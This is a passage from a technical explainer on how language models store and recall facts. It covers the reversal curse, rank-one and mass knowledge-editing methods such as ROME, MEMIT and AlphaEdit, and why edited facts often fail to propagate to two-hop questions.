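A lack of training in reverse can't fully explain why models fail to reverse facts. Wang and Sun's models, which were trained with one vector per entity, learned to reverse test facts they had seen in only one direction. They generalised from other entities' facts, which they had seen in both directions. GPT-3 had also seen other entities' facts in both directions, but it didn't generalise from them to the test facts.

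Wang and Sun then kept the facts the same but gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth. So these models could learn the logic of reversal but failed once they had to connect it to names.

Wang and Sun conjecture that models fail to reverse facts because they represent an entity differently as a subject and as an answer. To test this, they trained a model to predict the vector that its own lower layers produce when they process the answer, instead of the answer's tokens. The model also had to distinguish this vector from those of other entities in the same batch. This design, a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), gives an entity the same code as a subject and as an answer, which a shared filler code requires. The resulting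 models could reverse many facts that appeared in only one direction in training.

The repair was only partial. Deeper models did worse, and some scored close to zero when 20 entities shared each name token. Wang and Sun attribute this to interference, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others with similar names. Accuracy rose considerably when they replaced part of the lower layers with a memory layer, which in effect gives each distinct name its own entry. The memory layer did not help a transformer trained with the ordinary objective, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and interference is a further one.

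They also showed that a shared filler code lets a model use a result it has worked out in further calculations. Suppose a model learns that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y is Z. It can work out that the sum is 8, but it can use Z in another calculation only if it stores 8 as the value of Z, which takes a reversal. Models with the new objective and the memory layer could do this several times in a row. On large problems they outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models from 2025 that had all the facts in their prompts.

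These experiments make inconsistency a good explanation for small transformers with artificial names. It is still a conjecture for deployed language models, because Wang and Sun did not compare an entity's two representations inside such a model. Their repair also required them to specify where in the network an entity's representation forms, and the memory layer assumes that each entity has exactly one name. A real model has to connect many names to one entity, and the entity cells suggest that some models have learned to do so.

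### Where the reversal curse stands now

For well-known facts, the gap is now much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is the item the article mentions second, and the answer to a reverse question is the item it mentions first. Among facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones when it had to respond immediately. When it could reason first, the gap fell from nine points to two. The facts differ from those in the GPT-4 test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the failure is far from total.

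Recent models still almost always fail to reverse facts that they learn from a small amount of one-directional training. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on invented facts, many of them stated in both orders, but it scored close to 0% on the reversals it had not seen. Training it to fill in masked words raised its score to 45% for facts about fictional celebrities and 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. Editing a fact is more like the training in these experiments than like learning a fact from Wikipedia, which may appear on the web many times and in both orders.

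Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this format, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

I don't think this follows. In their example, the model has to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can retrieve what it has stored about Oasis and find the Boardwalk there, which needs only the forward link. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, if the model writes down some likely bands and then checks what it can recall about each. We should expect both results from a model that retrieves facts well from an entity's name but retrieves the name poorly from the facts.

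### Why both findings can be true

The entity cells are evidence that facts share a slot in the sense of a shared entity record. The reversal curse doesn't contradict this, because it is evidence against a shared slot in a different sense, a shared filler code.

The order of the layers shows how a model can have the first without the second. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Japan cell is in layer 1 and responds at the token "Japan" in the text. If Geva and colleagues' account also holds for this model, an answer such as "Japan" emerges in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. Layer 1 has already run at that token by then, and a transformer cannot pass information back to an earlier layer at the same token. The cell can therefore respond to the answer only after the model has written "Japan" and reads it as part of the text.

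The Golden Gate Bridge feature complicates this a little. It responds when the model reads about the bridge, and it makes the model name the bridge when researchers turn it up, so some representations affect both reading and producing. But the feature might only make the model treat the conversation as being about the bridge, and the model could then produce the name in the usual way. Hochman and colleagues also found second sets of layers, deeper in the model, that can enrich an entity's representation if the early ones do not. These could also help in principle, but in that experiment they still started from the tokens of the name, not from an answer the model had just worked out.

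This suggests that training on "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" could add Japan to what the model retrieves when it reads her name. But there is little reason to expect the model to answer "Lena Hart" when asked who recently became a Japanese citizen. The question about her head of state is hard for a related reason, because the model has to use a country it has only just retrieved as if it had read the country's name.

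We also don't know how much of a record the model has of someone like her. Yona and colleagues studied 200 popular entities, and facts about obscure ones seem harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original Wikipedia passage. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. When asked for the stored facts without the passage, and without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of those from the popular pages but 63.3% of those from the obscure pages. Recalling many facts about little-known people may therefore depend on the context in which the model learned them, so reading the name may not be enough.

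## What editing methods write, and where

If a model reads many of a person's attributes from the vector at the last token of their name, an editor can try to change one attribute by changing what the model adds to that vector. The best-known editing methods do this by treating an MLP layer as a lookup table and writing a new entry into it.

### An MLP layer as a key-value memory

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, W_in, turns the vector x at a token into a longer vector k, with one number for each neuron. The second, W, turns k into the output m that the layer adds to the residual stream:

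k = σ(W_in x) and m = Wk

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each neuron works as a memory cell. Its input weights are a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its column of W is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. The layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

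In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use "key" for something larger, the whole vector k of all the neurons' activations, so an entity cell would be one entry in it. They treat W as a linear associative memory, a matrix chosen so that Wk_i is as close as possible to v_i for many key-value pairs (k_i, v_i). Because W is linear, it maps nearly identical keys to nearly identical values unless its entries are very large.

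### The ROME edit

Meng and colleagues chose where to write using a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then restored single activations to their original values. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

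Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W in one middle layer. For Lena Hart's new citizenship, it has three steps:

1. Choose the key k*. Run the model on short texts that end with "Lena Hart", each with a different random opening, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. Optimise the value v*. Keep the weights fixed, put a trial vector in place of the layer's output at that token, and adjust the vector until the model completes "Lena Hart is a citizen of" with "Japan".
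3. Write the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

W′ is the edited matrix, and v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and describes which patterns of neuron activity are common. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, gives more weight to the unusual parts of k*. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k* equals v*. Of all matrices that meet this condition, W′ fits the old pairs best.

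In a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula. Let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Lena Hart's key be k* = (2, 1). The layer's current output for her is (2, 1), and suppose the optimisation gives v* = (2, 6). The gap is (0, 5) and k*ᵀk* is 5. The formula adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), so W′ has rows (1, 0) and (2, 2).

| Key | Dot product with k* | Output before | Output after |
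|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), Lena Hart | 5 | (2, 1) | (2, 6) |
| (1, −2), someone else | 0 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 1), a third person | 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |

The third person's key overlaps with Lena Hart's, so the edit also gives the third person three-fifths of the change meant for Lena. The same happens in real models. Baser and colleagues could predict how much an edit disturbs another fact from how similar the model's states are at the last tokens of the two facts' subjects.

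The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this to identify which layer someone has edited.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements one at a time from CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 such statements. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer did as well on the original prompt, but reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they don't show that the model would give the new one.

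### One address for everything about a person

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so every sentence that starts with "Lena Hart" produces the same key at "Hart", whether it continues with "is a citizen of" or "was born in". The key therefore identifies the entity rather than a particular fact about it.

ROME therefore cannot write to Lena Hart's citizenship alone. After the edit, the layer outputs v* at her name whatever the question, and later layers must extract the relevant attribute from the result. So v* must contain the new citizenship and preserve what the layer contributed before about her birthplace, profession and employer.

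Meng and colleagues add a term to the optimisation for this purpose. The quantity they minimise over trial vectors z is

L(z) = −log P_z(Japan | Lena Hart is a citizen of) + D_KL(P_z(· | Lena Hart is a) ‖ P(· | Lena Hart is a))

averaged over random openings in the first term. P_z is the model's prediction with z in place, and P is its original prediction. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The first term pushes the model towards "Japan", and the second penalises any change in how it continues "Lena Hart is a". They call the problem it addresses "essence drift".

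If Lena Hart was a violinist before the edit, the second term should help keep her one. It doesn't directly cover her birthplace or employer, so it protects them only if changing them would also change the continuation of "Lena Hart is a". It can also work against the edit, since a natural continuation would name her old nationality.

When the relation comes before the name, as in "The citizenship of Lena Hart is", the state at "Hart" can also contain the relation. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For different facts about one person, it was exactly 0 when the name came first and 10.5 when the relation did. For facts about different people, it was about 26 with either word order. So the relation can affect the key, but much less than the name does.

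An edit keyed to "Lena Hart" also doesn't change the answers to questions that never mention her. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in one direction, so changing a fact and its reverse takes two edits. Here, the second edit would need a key for Japan.

### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage each other. Its performance on GPT-J started to decline at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, the model preferred the new answer only 50.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

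Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. MEMIT doesn't require each new pair to hold exactly. It looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest total squared error over the old and new pairs:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the desired and current outputs. C₀, which represents the old keys, is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the method protects old associations.

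With one new fact, this is the ROME formula with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator. In the two-dimensional example, the denominator would be 6 instead of 5, so Lena Hart's output would move five-sixths of the way to its target. A larger C₀ would make the step smaller.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a state at the subject's last token in layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies one-sixth of the change needed to reach that state, layer 4 supplies one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, MEMIT must recompute the keys and the remaining change after each step because editing one layer alters the input to all later ones.

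After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 98.9% on the original prompts and 88.6% on paraphrases. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning had a slightly higher success rate on the original prompts but left the model unable to write coherent text.

### Several facts about one person

CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, so these tests hardly ever used MEMIT to change two facts about the same subject. Such edits require the method to store different values under one key. For example, the layer might need to output v₁ at "Lena Hart" for her citizenship and v₂ for her employer, but a matrix can give only one output for one input.

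If n facts share a key and we ignore the old associations, the least-squares solution changes the layer's output by the average of the n changes that the facts require. Each fact gets one nth of the change it needs, mixed with changes meant for the others.

Dong and colleagues tested this with 100 facts about one person, John Smith, and 100 facts with the same relations and objects but a different person each time. When the facts shared a subject, MEMIT's success rate fell sharply in batches of two and was below 50% in batches of ten. Their fix, MEMIT-Merge, groups the facts by subject and optimises one value per subject to produce all of that subject's new answers.

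| Success rate with 100 facts per batch | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

In smaller batches, MEMIT-Merge kept a success rate above 90% where MEMIT's fell to about 50%. So one value can hold several new attributes, and the conflict between separately optimised values explains much of MEMIT's failure. But when the merged value has to hold 100 facts, many of the edits fail.

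Making the edits one after another doesn't solve the problem. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 each. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method, the first edit in a sequence did much worse when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. The keys of two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction.

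We should expect this from the ROME formula, because a second edit at the same key replaces the layer's whole output for that key. If engineers change Lena Hart's citizenship and then her employer, the second optimisation does not directly require the model to keep the new citizenship.

A slight difference between two keys helps only a little in giving them different values. If an edited matrix W′ maps k₁ to v₁ and k₂ to v₂, then W′(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂, so W′ has to stretch a small difference between keys into a large difference between values. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, for groups of related facts, that the matrix has to be larger when the keys are closer together or the values are further apart.

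### Confining an edit to unused directions

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones, so it always gives up some accuracy on the old ones. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, tries to avoid this by making only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of old keys. If the columns of K₀ are those keys, AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P that removes every direction the keys use:

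(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, because PK₀ = 0

Such changes lie in the null space of K₀. Fang and colleagues computed the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The keys have some component in almost every direction, so they kept the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01, along which the keys' components are very small. The protection is almost exact for the sampled keys, but doesn't cover keys that differ from them.

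Suppose all the protected keys in the two-dimensional example point along (1, 0). P then keeps only the second number of a key, so it turns k* = (2, 1) into (0, 1). If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the edit must add a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 5) to reach the same v*. The output for the protected key (1, 0) stays the same, whereas ROME would have changed it by 2. But confining an edit can make it larger in the remaining directions. Here, the output for the unprotected key (0, 1) changes by 5, compared with 1 under ROME.

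The projection also can't protect Lena Hart's birthplace from a change to her citizenship, because both facts share a key. If her key lay entirely in the protected directions, Pk* would be zero and AlphaEdit couldn't change any fact about her.

After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. In GPT-J the rates were closer, at 99.8% with AlphaEdit and 98.6% with MEMIT. Accuracy on similar subjects in Llama-3-8B fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover all the facts an editor would want to preserve.

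Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", obtained almost the same success rates on the original models. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Results on newer model families were uneven, which they attribute to the method's assumptions about model architecture.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning has no step in which anyone chooses an address. The engineer supplies text and training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on it. For the matrix W in one MLP layer, a step of plain gradient descent is

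W′ = W − η Σ_t g_t k_tᵀ

where η is the step size, k_t is the key at token t, and g_t describes how the error depends on the layer's output at that token. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, like a ROME edit. But the sum covers all the tokens in the training text, so the model may store part of the new fact at "citizen" and "of" as well as at "Hart".

The state at "of" can already contain the whole question, so training can link the question's wording to "Japan" there without changing what the model retrieves at Lena Hart's name. This is one way fine-tuning could produce the separate associations that a training set with so little variety encourages.

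LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It leaves W unchanged and learns an addition BA, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. A ROME edit has the same form, with one column and one row. ROME calculates the row from the subject's key, while LoRA learns both matrices from the training text, usually in many layers at once. LoRA's low rank limits how complex the change can be, but doesn't restrict the change to a particular entity.

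Fine-tuning can write at many tokens, so facts about one person don't have to share a single key. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 67% on 100 facts about one subject and 73% on facts about different subjects, a much smaller gap than MEMIT's. In the other three models, fine-tuning did slightly better with one subject, but its success rates were only 23% to 52%. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer, as Meng and colleagues did in their comparison with ROME, so neither result is strong evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the whole network.

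### Whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of these facts, causal tracing pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and checked whether the edits worked better where the trace was stronger.

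The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, while the strength of the causal trace explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, stronger traces went with slightly less successful edits.

Part of the reason may be that the test was too easy. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so scores varied little between facts, which left little variation for the traces to explain. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion using scores for paraphrases and for similar subjects. They also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the traces explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

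Tracing may still be useful for choosing which token to edit at. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens, it worked best at the subject's last token, as tracing had suggested. Hase and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody had tested it fact by fact.

Later work found that the choice of layer matters more than it appears to from direct questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME at four layers of GPT-J.

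| Layer edited | New answer preferred on the original prompt | Correct answers to rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 89.6% |
| 15 | 97% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 94% | 31.7% |

The second column falls far more than the first, though the two come from different sets of facts. He and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a question changes the subject's key, so it no longer matches the key the edit used. The edited layer also affects whether the model can use the new fact in a two-hop question. These results are a reason to edit early layers, but they don't strengthen the case for choosing the layer by tracing, because He and colleagues didn't test whether a fact's own trace predicts the best layer for it.

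Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute, which would explain why edits succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. This fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can usually recall a fact through a second set of layers. It also means that a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer originally stored the fact. In Lena Hart's case, the edit may have left the weights that supplied her old country unchanged and added a stronger signal for Japan at her name. A question that draws on those weights without triggering the new signal could still get the old answer.

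## Why edited facts often fail to reach their consequences

Strengthening the signal for Japan at Lena Hart's name is of limited use if the model's answers to questions that depend on her citizenship don't change. Early tests such as CounterFact hardly checked whether editing methods changed such answers. Two benchmarks introduced in 2023 tested the consequences of edits, and methods that had done well on the earlier tests did badly.

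### The first tests of propagation

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from facts in the public database Wikidata. It applies six tests to an edit. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
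| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted a test only if the edit itself had worked and the model could already recall the relevant facts before the edit, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. GPT-2 edited with ROME passed about 38% of each kind of compositionality test and 27% of the logical ones. Accuracy on subject aliasing was much higher, at least 86.8% for every model and method.

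After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of the failures that the researchers examined. In the rest, they avoided answering, for example with "unknown", or gave a new wrong answer. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better than changing the weights. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

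The other benchmark, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), uses chains of two to four facts. The researchers kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one by one, changed at least one of the facts, and asked for the end of the chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the edited model should say Beijing.

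GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions before any edits. After ROME edits, it could state 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions. Each question was asked in three wordings, and one right answer was enough to count as correct. MEMIT and fine-tuning did no better. The edited models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

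MQuAKE's chains are also simpler than many real questions, because every step has one answer. *CompKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) added questions about lists, such as where two films were both shot, and edits that add or remove list items. On these questions, a method that keeps edits in an external memory scored 39% with GPT-4o-mini but 4% with a small Qwen2.5 model.

### Two kinds of two-hop question

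A two-hop question can use the edited fact as its first step or its last. In the question about Lena Hart's head of state, the edited fact comes first, and the new country is only an intermediate step to a fact the model learned before the edit. But if she leads a string quartet and someone asks which country the quartet's leader is a citizen of, the edited fact comes last, and the answer is "Japan", the word the edit trained the model to output.

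Many scores combine questions whose answer is the new word with bridge questions, where the new word is only a step towards the answer. Shi found that in 241 of 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE, the edited fact was the second hop, so the answer was the new word. Across three models, fine-tuning scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on these questions and about 0.30 on bridge questions. In Qwen2.5-7B the combined score was 0.71, which makes fine-tuning look much better at propagation than it is. RippleEdits separates the two kinds, as compositionality I and II, and Shi found a similar gap there.

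Even the high scores may partly reflect spillover, since a model that has just been trained to answer "Japan" might give that answer to any question about citizenship. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 42% of its correct answers about the same relation for other subjects. Fine-tuned models also tend to answer with the bridge entity itself. When an edit made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the model completed "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is" with "Latvia". This mistake accounted for between 25% and 56% of the errors on bridge questions, depending on the model and the training data.

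### When the second lookup comes too late

A model that answers a bridge question immediately has to find the country and then look up its head of state in a single pass through its layers. This is called latent two-hop reasoning, because the model never writes the bridge down. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied it in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical question asked for the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine". The study excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since the model may not need both steps for those.

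To find out which entity a vector represented, they inserted it into another prompt that asked the model to describe an entity. The vector at "Imagine" produced John Lennon in 41% to 78% of cases, usually starting in the early layers. The final answer, Yoko Ono, tended to appear in later layers, at the last token of the question, so the models seem to do one lookup after the other.

This order could explain some failures. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer and reran the question with that vector in an earlier layer, which gave the model more layers in which to work out the answer. They used questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. For 32% to 66% of these, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

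That range is an upper limit, because the researchers had to know the right answer to tell which choice had worked. Some of the successes may also be luck, since there were hundreds of possible pairs of layers. The timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

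### The two-hop curse

Real facts make latent reasoning hard to study, because a model may have seen the answer to a two-hop question in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore invented facts for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. The models learned the single facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. An earlier title of the paper called this the two-hop curse.

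The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. If training stored each fact at a random depth, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the models should answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts only in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only in layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help.

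The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, and when the second fact came from pretraining. For example, the researchers taught Llama the favourite programming languages of fictional people and asked who created each person's favourite. Llama answered questions of this type correctly about 20% of the time, although it knew about 65% of the second facts. Editing Lena Hart's citizenship resembles this case, because the new fact about her leads to an old fact about Japan.

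Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns Hay's name in a form it can use as an answer, while the second lookup requires a form it can use as a subject. If so, the model lacks a shared filler code, which is also Wang and Sun's explanation for the reversal curse.

### What the second lookup reads

Shi tested a version of this idea on edited Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B models. Shi first looked for where an unedited model reads the bridge, using questions containing a description, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Shi replaced the vector at the description's last token with the vector the model computes at "Japan" when it reads "This is about Japan".

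In the early to middle layers, the replacement raised accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26. Naming the country in the question gave 0.22–0.34, so the replacement achieved most of the possible gain. It didn't help in late layers. Shi also blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge from a certain layer onwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking from layer 24 of 28 preserved 99% of the correct answers, so the model has finished reading the bridge by then. Shi calls the layers in which the model reads the bridge the reading window.

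Fine-tuning on a new fact hardly moves the bridge's vector within this window. Shi measured how far this vector was from the new entity's vector, on a scale where 0 means identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it. The bridge's vector was closer to the new entity's than to the old one's in only 38% of questions.

Shi then replaced only the bridge's vector in models that had already learned the new fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28, depending on the training method, to 0.54–0.55. In the other two models, it rose to 0.35–0.51. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The second lookup therefore still works after fine-tuning. The model can find Japan's head of state, but the vector at "Lena Hart's country" doesn't represent Japan when the model reads it.

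### Training the bridge directly

Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss on sentences that state the new fact. In L_read, h_t(d(s)) is the edited model's vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e_t(o) is the original model's vector for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Both vectors come from layer t, where the reading window ends. L_keep measures how far the vectors for other people's countries have moved from their original values. The weight w is 3. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

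| Accuracy on 213 bridge questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Unedited model, with its original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Surprisingly, a model reasons better with a newly taught fact than with one it already knew. This may be partly because training makes answers shorter, which helps when only the first ten tokens count. But when Shi showed the models the same examples of short answers and used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, accuracy on the original chains still rose from 0.54 to 0.67. This suggests that pretraining, too, leaves many facts in a form that the second lookup can't use.

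The choice of target matters more than whether there is an extra loss. Shi kept everything else the same and trained the bridge towards either the direction that makes the model output "Japan" or the input vector for that word. Accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.27, slightly worse than with plain fine-tuning.

Across 18 training methods and variants on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on bridge questions correlated at r = 0.95 with the share of the reading window in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Several of the 18 are versions of LEGIBLE, which trains the bridge to be closer to the new entity, so there is less independent evidence than the correlation suggests. The comparison within methods that don't train for this is more convincing. These methods answered 36% to 45% of the questions correctly when the bridge happened to be closer to the new entity in most of the window,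 and 14% to 24% otherwise.

LEGIBLE disturbs other facts less than fine-tuning does, but it still disturbs many. In Qwen2.5-7B, it preserved 66% of correct answers about the same relation for other subjects and 92% of correct answers about unrelated facts, while fine-tuning preserved 42% and 83%. Most of the improvement for other subjects comes from L_keep, which used only three other subjects per edit. In a smaller test, using 30 raised the share preserved from 64% to 80%.

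The repair also applies to one fact at a time. When Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, the model got no better at using the relation's other facts. A linear map from bridge vectors to reading vectors, fitted on half of a set of authors, didn't help with the other half. A simple conversion might have worked for every entity if the model had a complete code for answers and another for subjects.

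These findings come from a single-author preprint that tested models much smaller than today's leading ones. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.38 with fine-tuning, 0.61 on its original facts and 0.78 with LEGIBLE. On the half-invented benchmark of Balesni and colleagues, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.17 to 0.49, while naming the bridge gave 0.67.

### When the question doesn't name the edited subject

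After an edit with AlphaEdit, a model answers bridge questions nearly as well as the unedited model does with its original facts, even though AlphaEdit doesn't treat the bridge specially. It writes to early MLP layers at the subject's name, where the model normally looks up facts about a subject. After AlphaEdit changed a fact in Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge was closer to the new entity in 68% of the reading window, and 93% to 99% of the answers about other subjects were preserved. AlphaEdit therefore looks like a good choice for editing Lena Hart's citizenship.

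AlphaEdit does much worse when the edited fact comes last in the chain. Suppose engineers use it to give Japan a new head of state, then ask who heads the country of which Lena Hart is a citizen. She was already a Japanese citizen before the edit. The edited fact is about Japan, which the question doesn't name. AlphaEdit answered 6% to 12% of such questions correctly when only the second fact was new, and 2% when both facts were.

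| Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes last | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | At least 0.81 | 0.71 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.19 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.83 |

The combined score thus flatters fine-tuning and hides what AlphaEdit does well.

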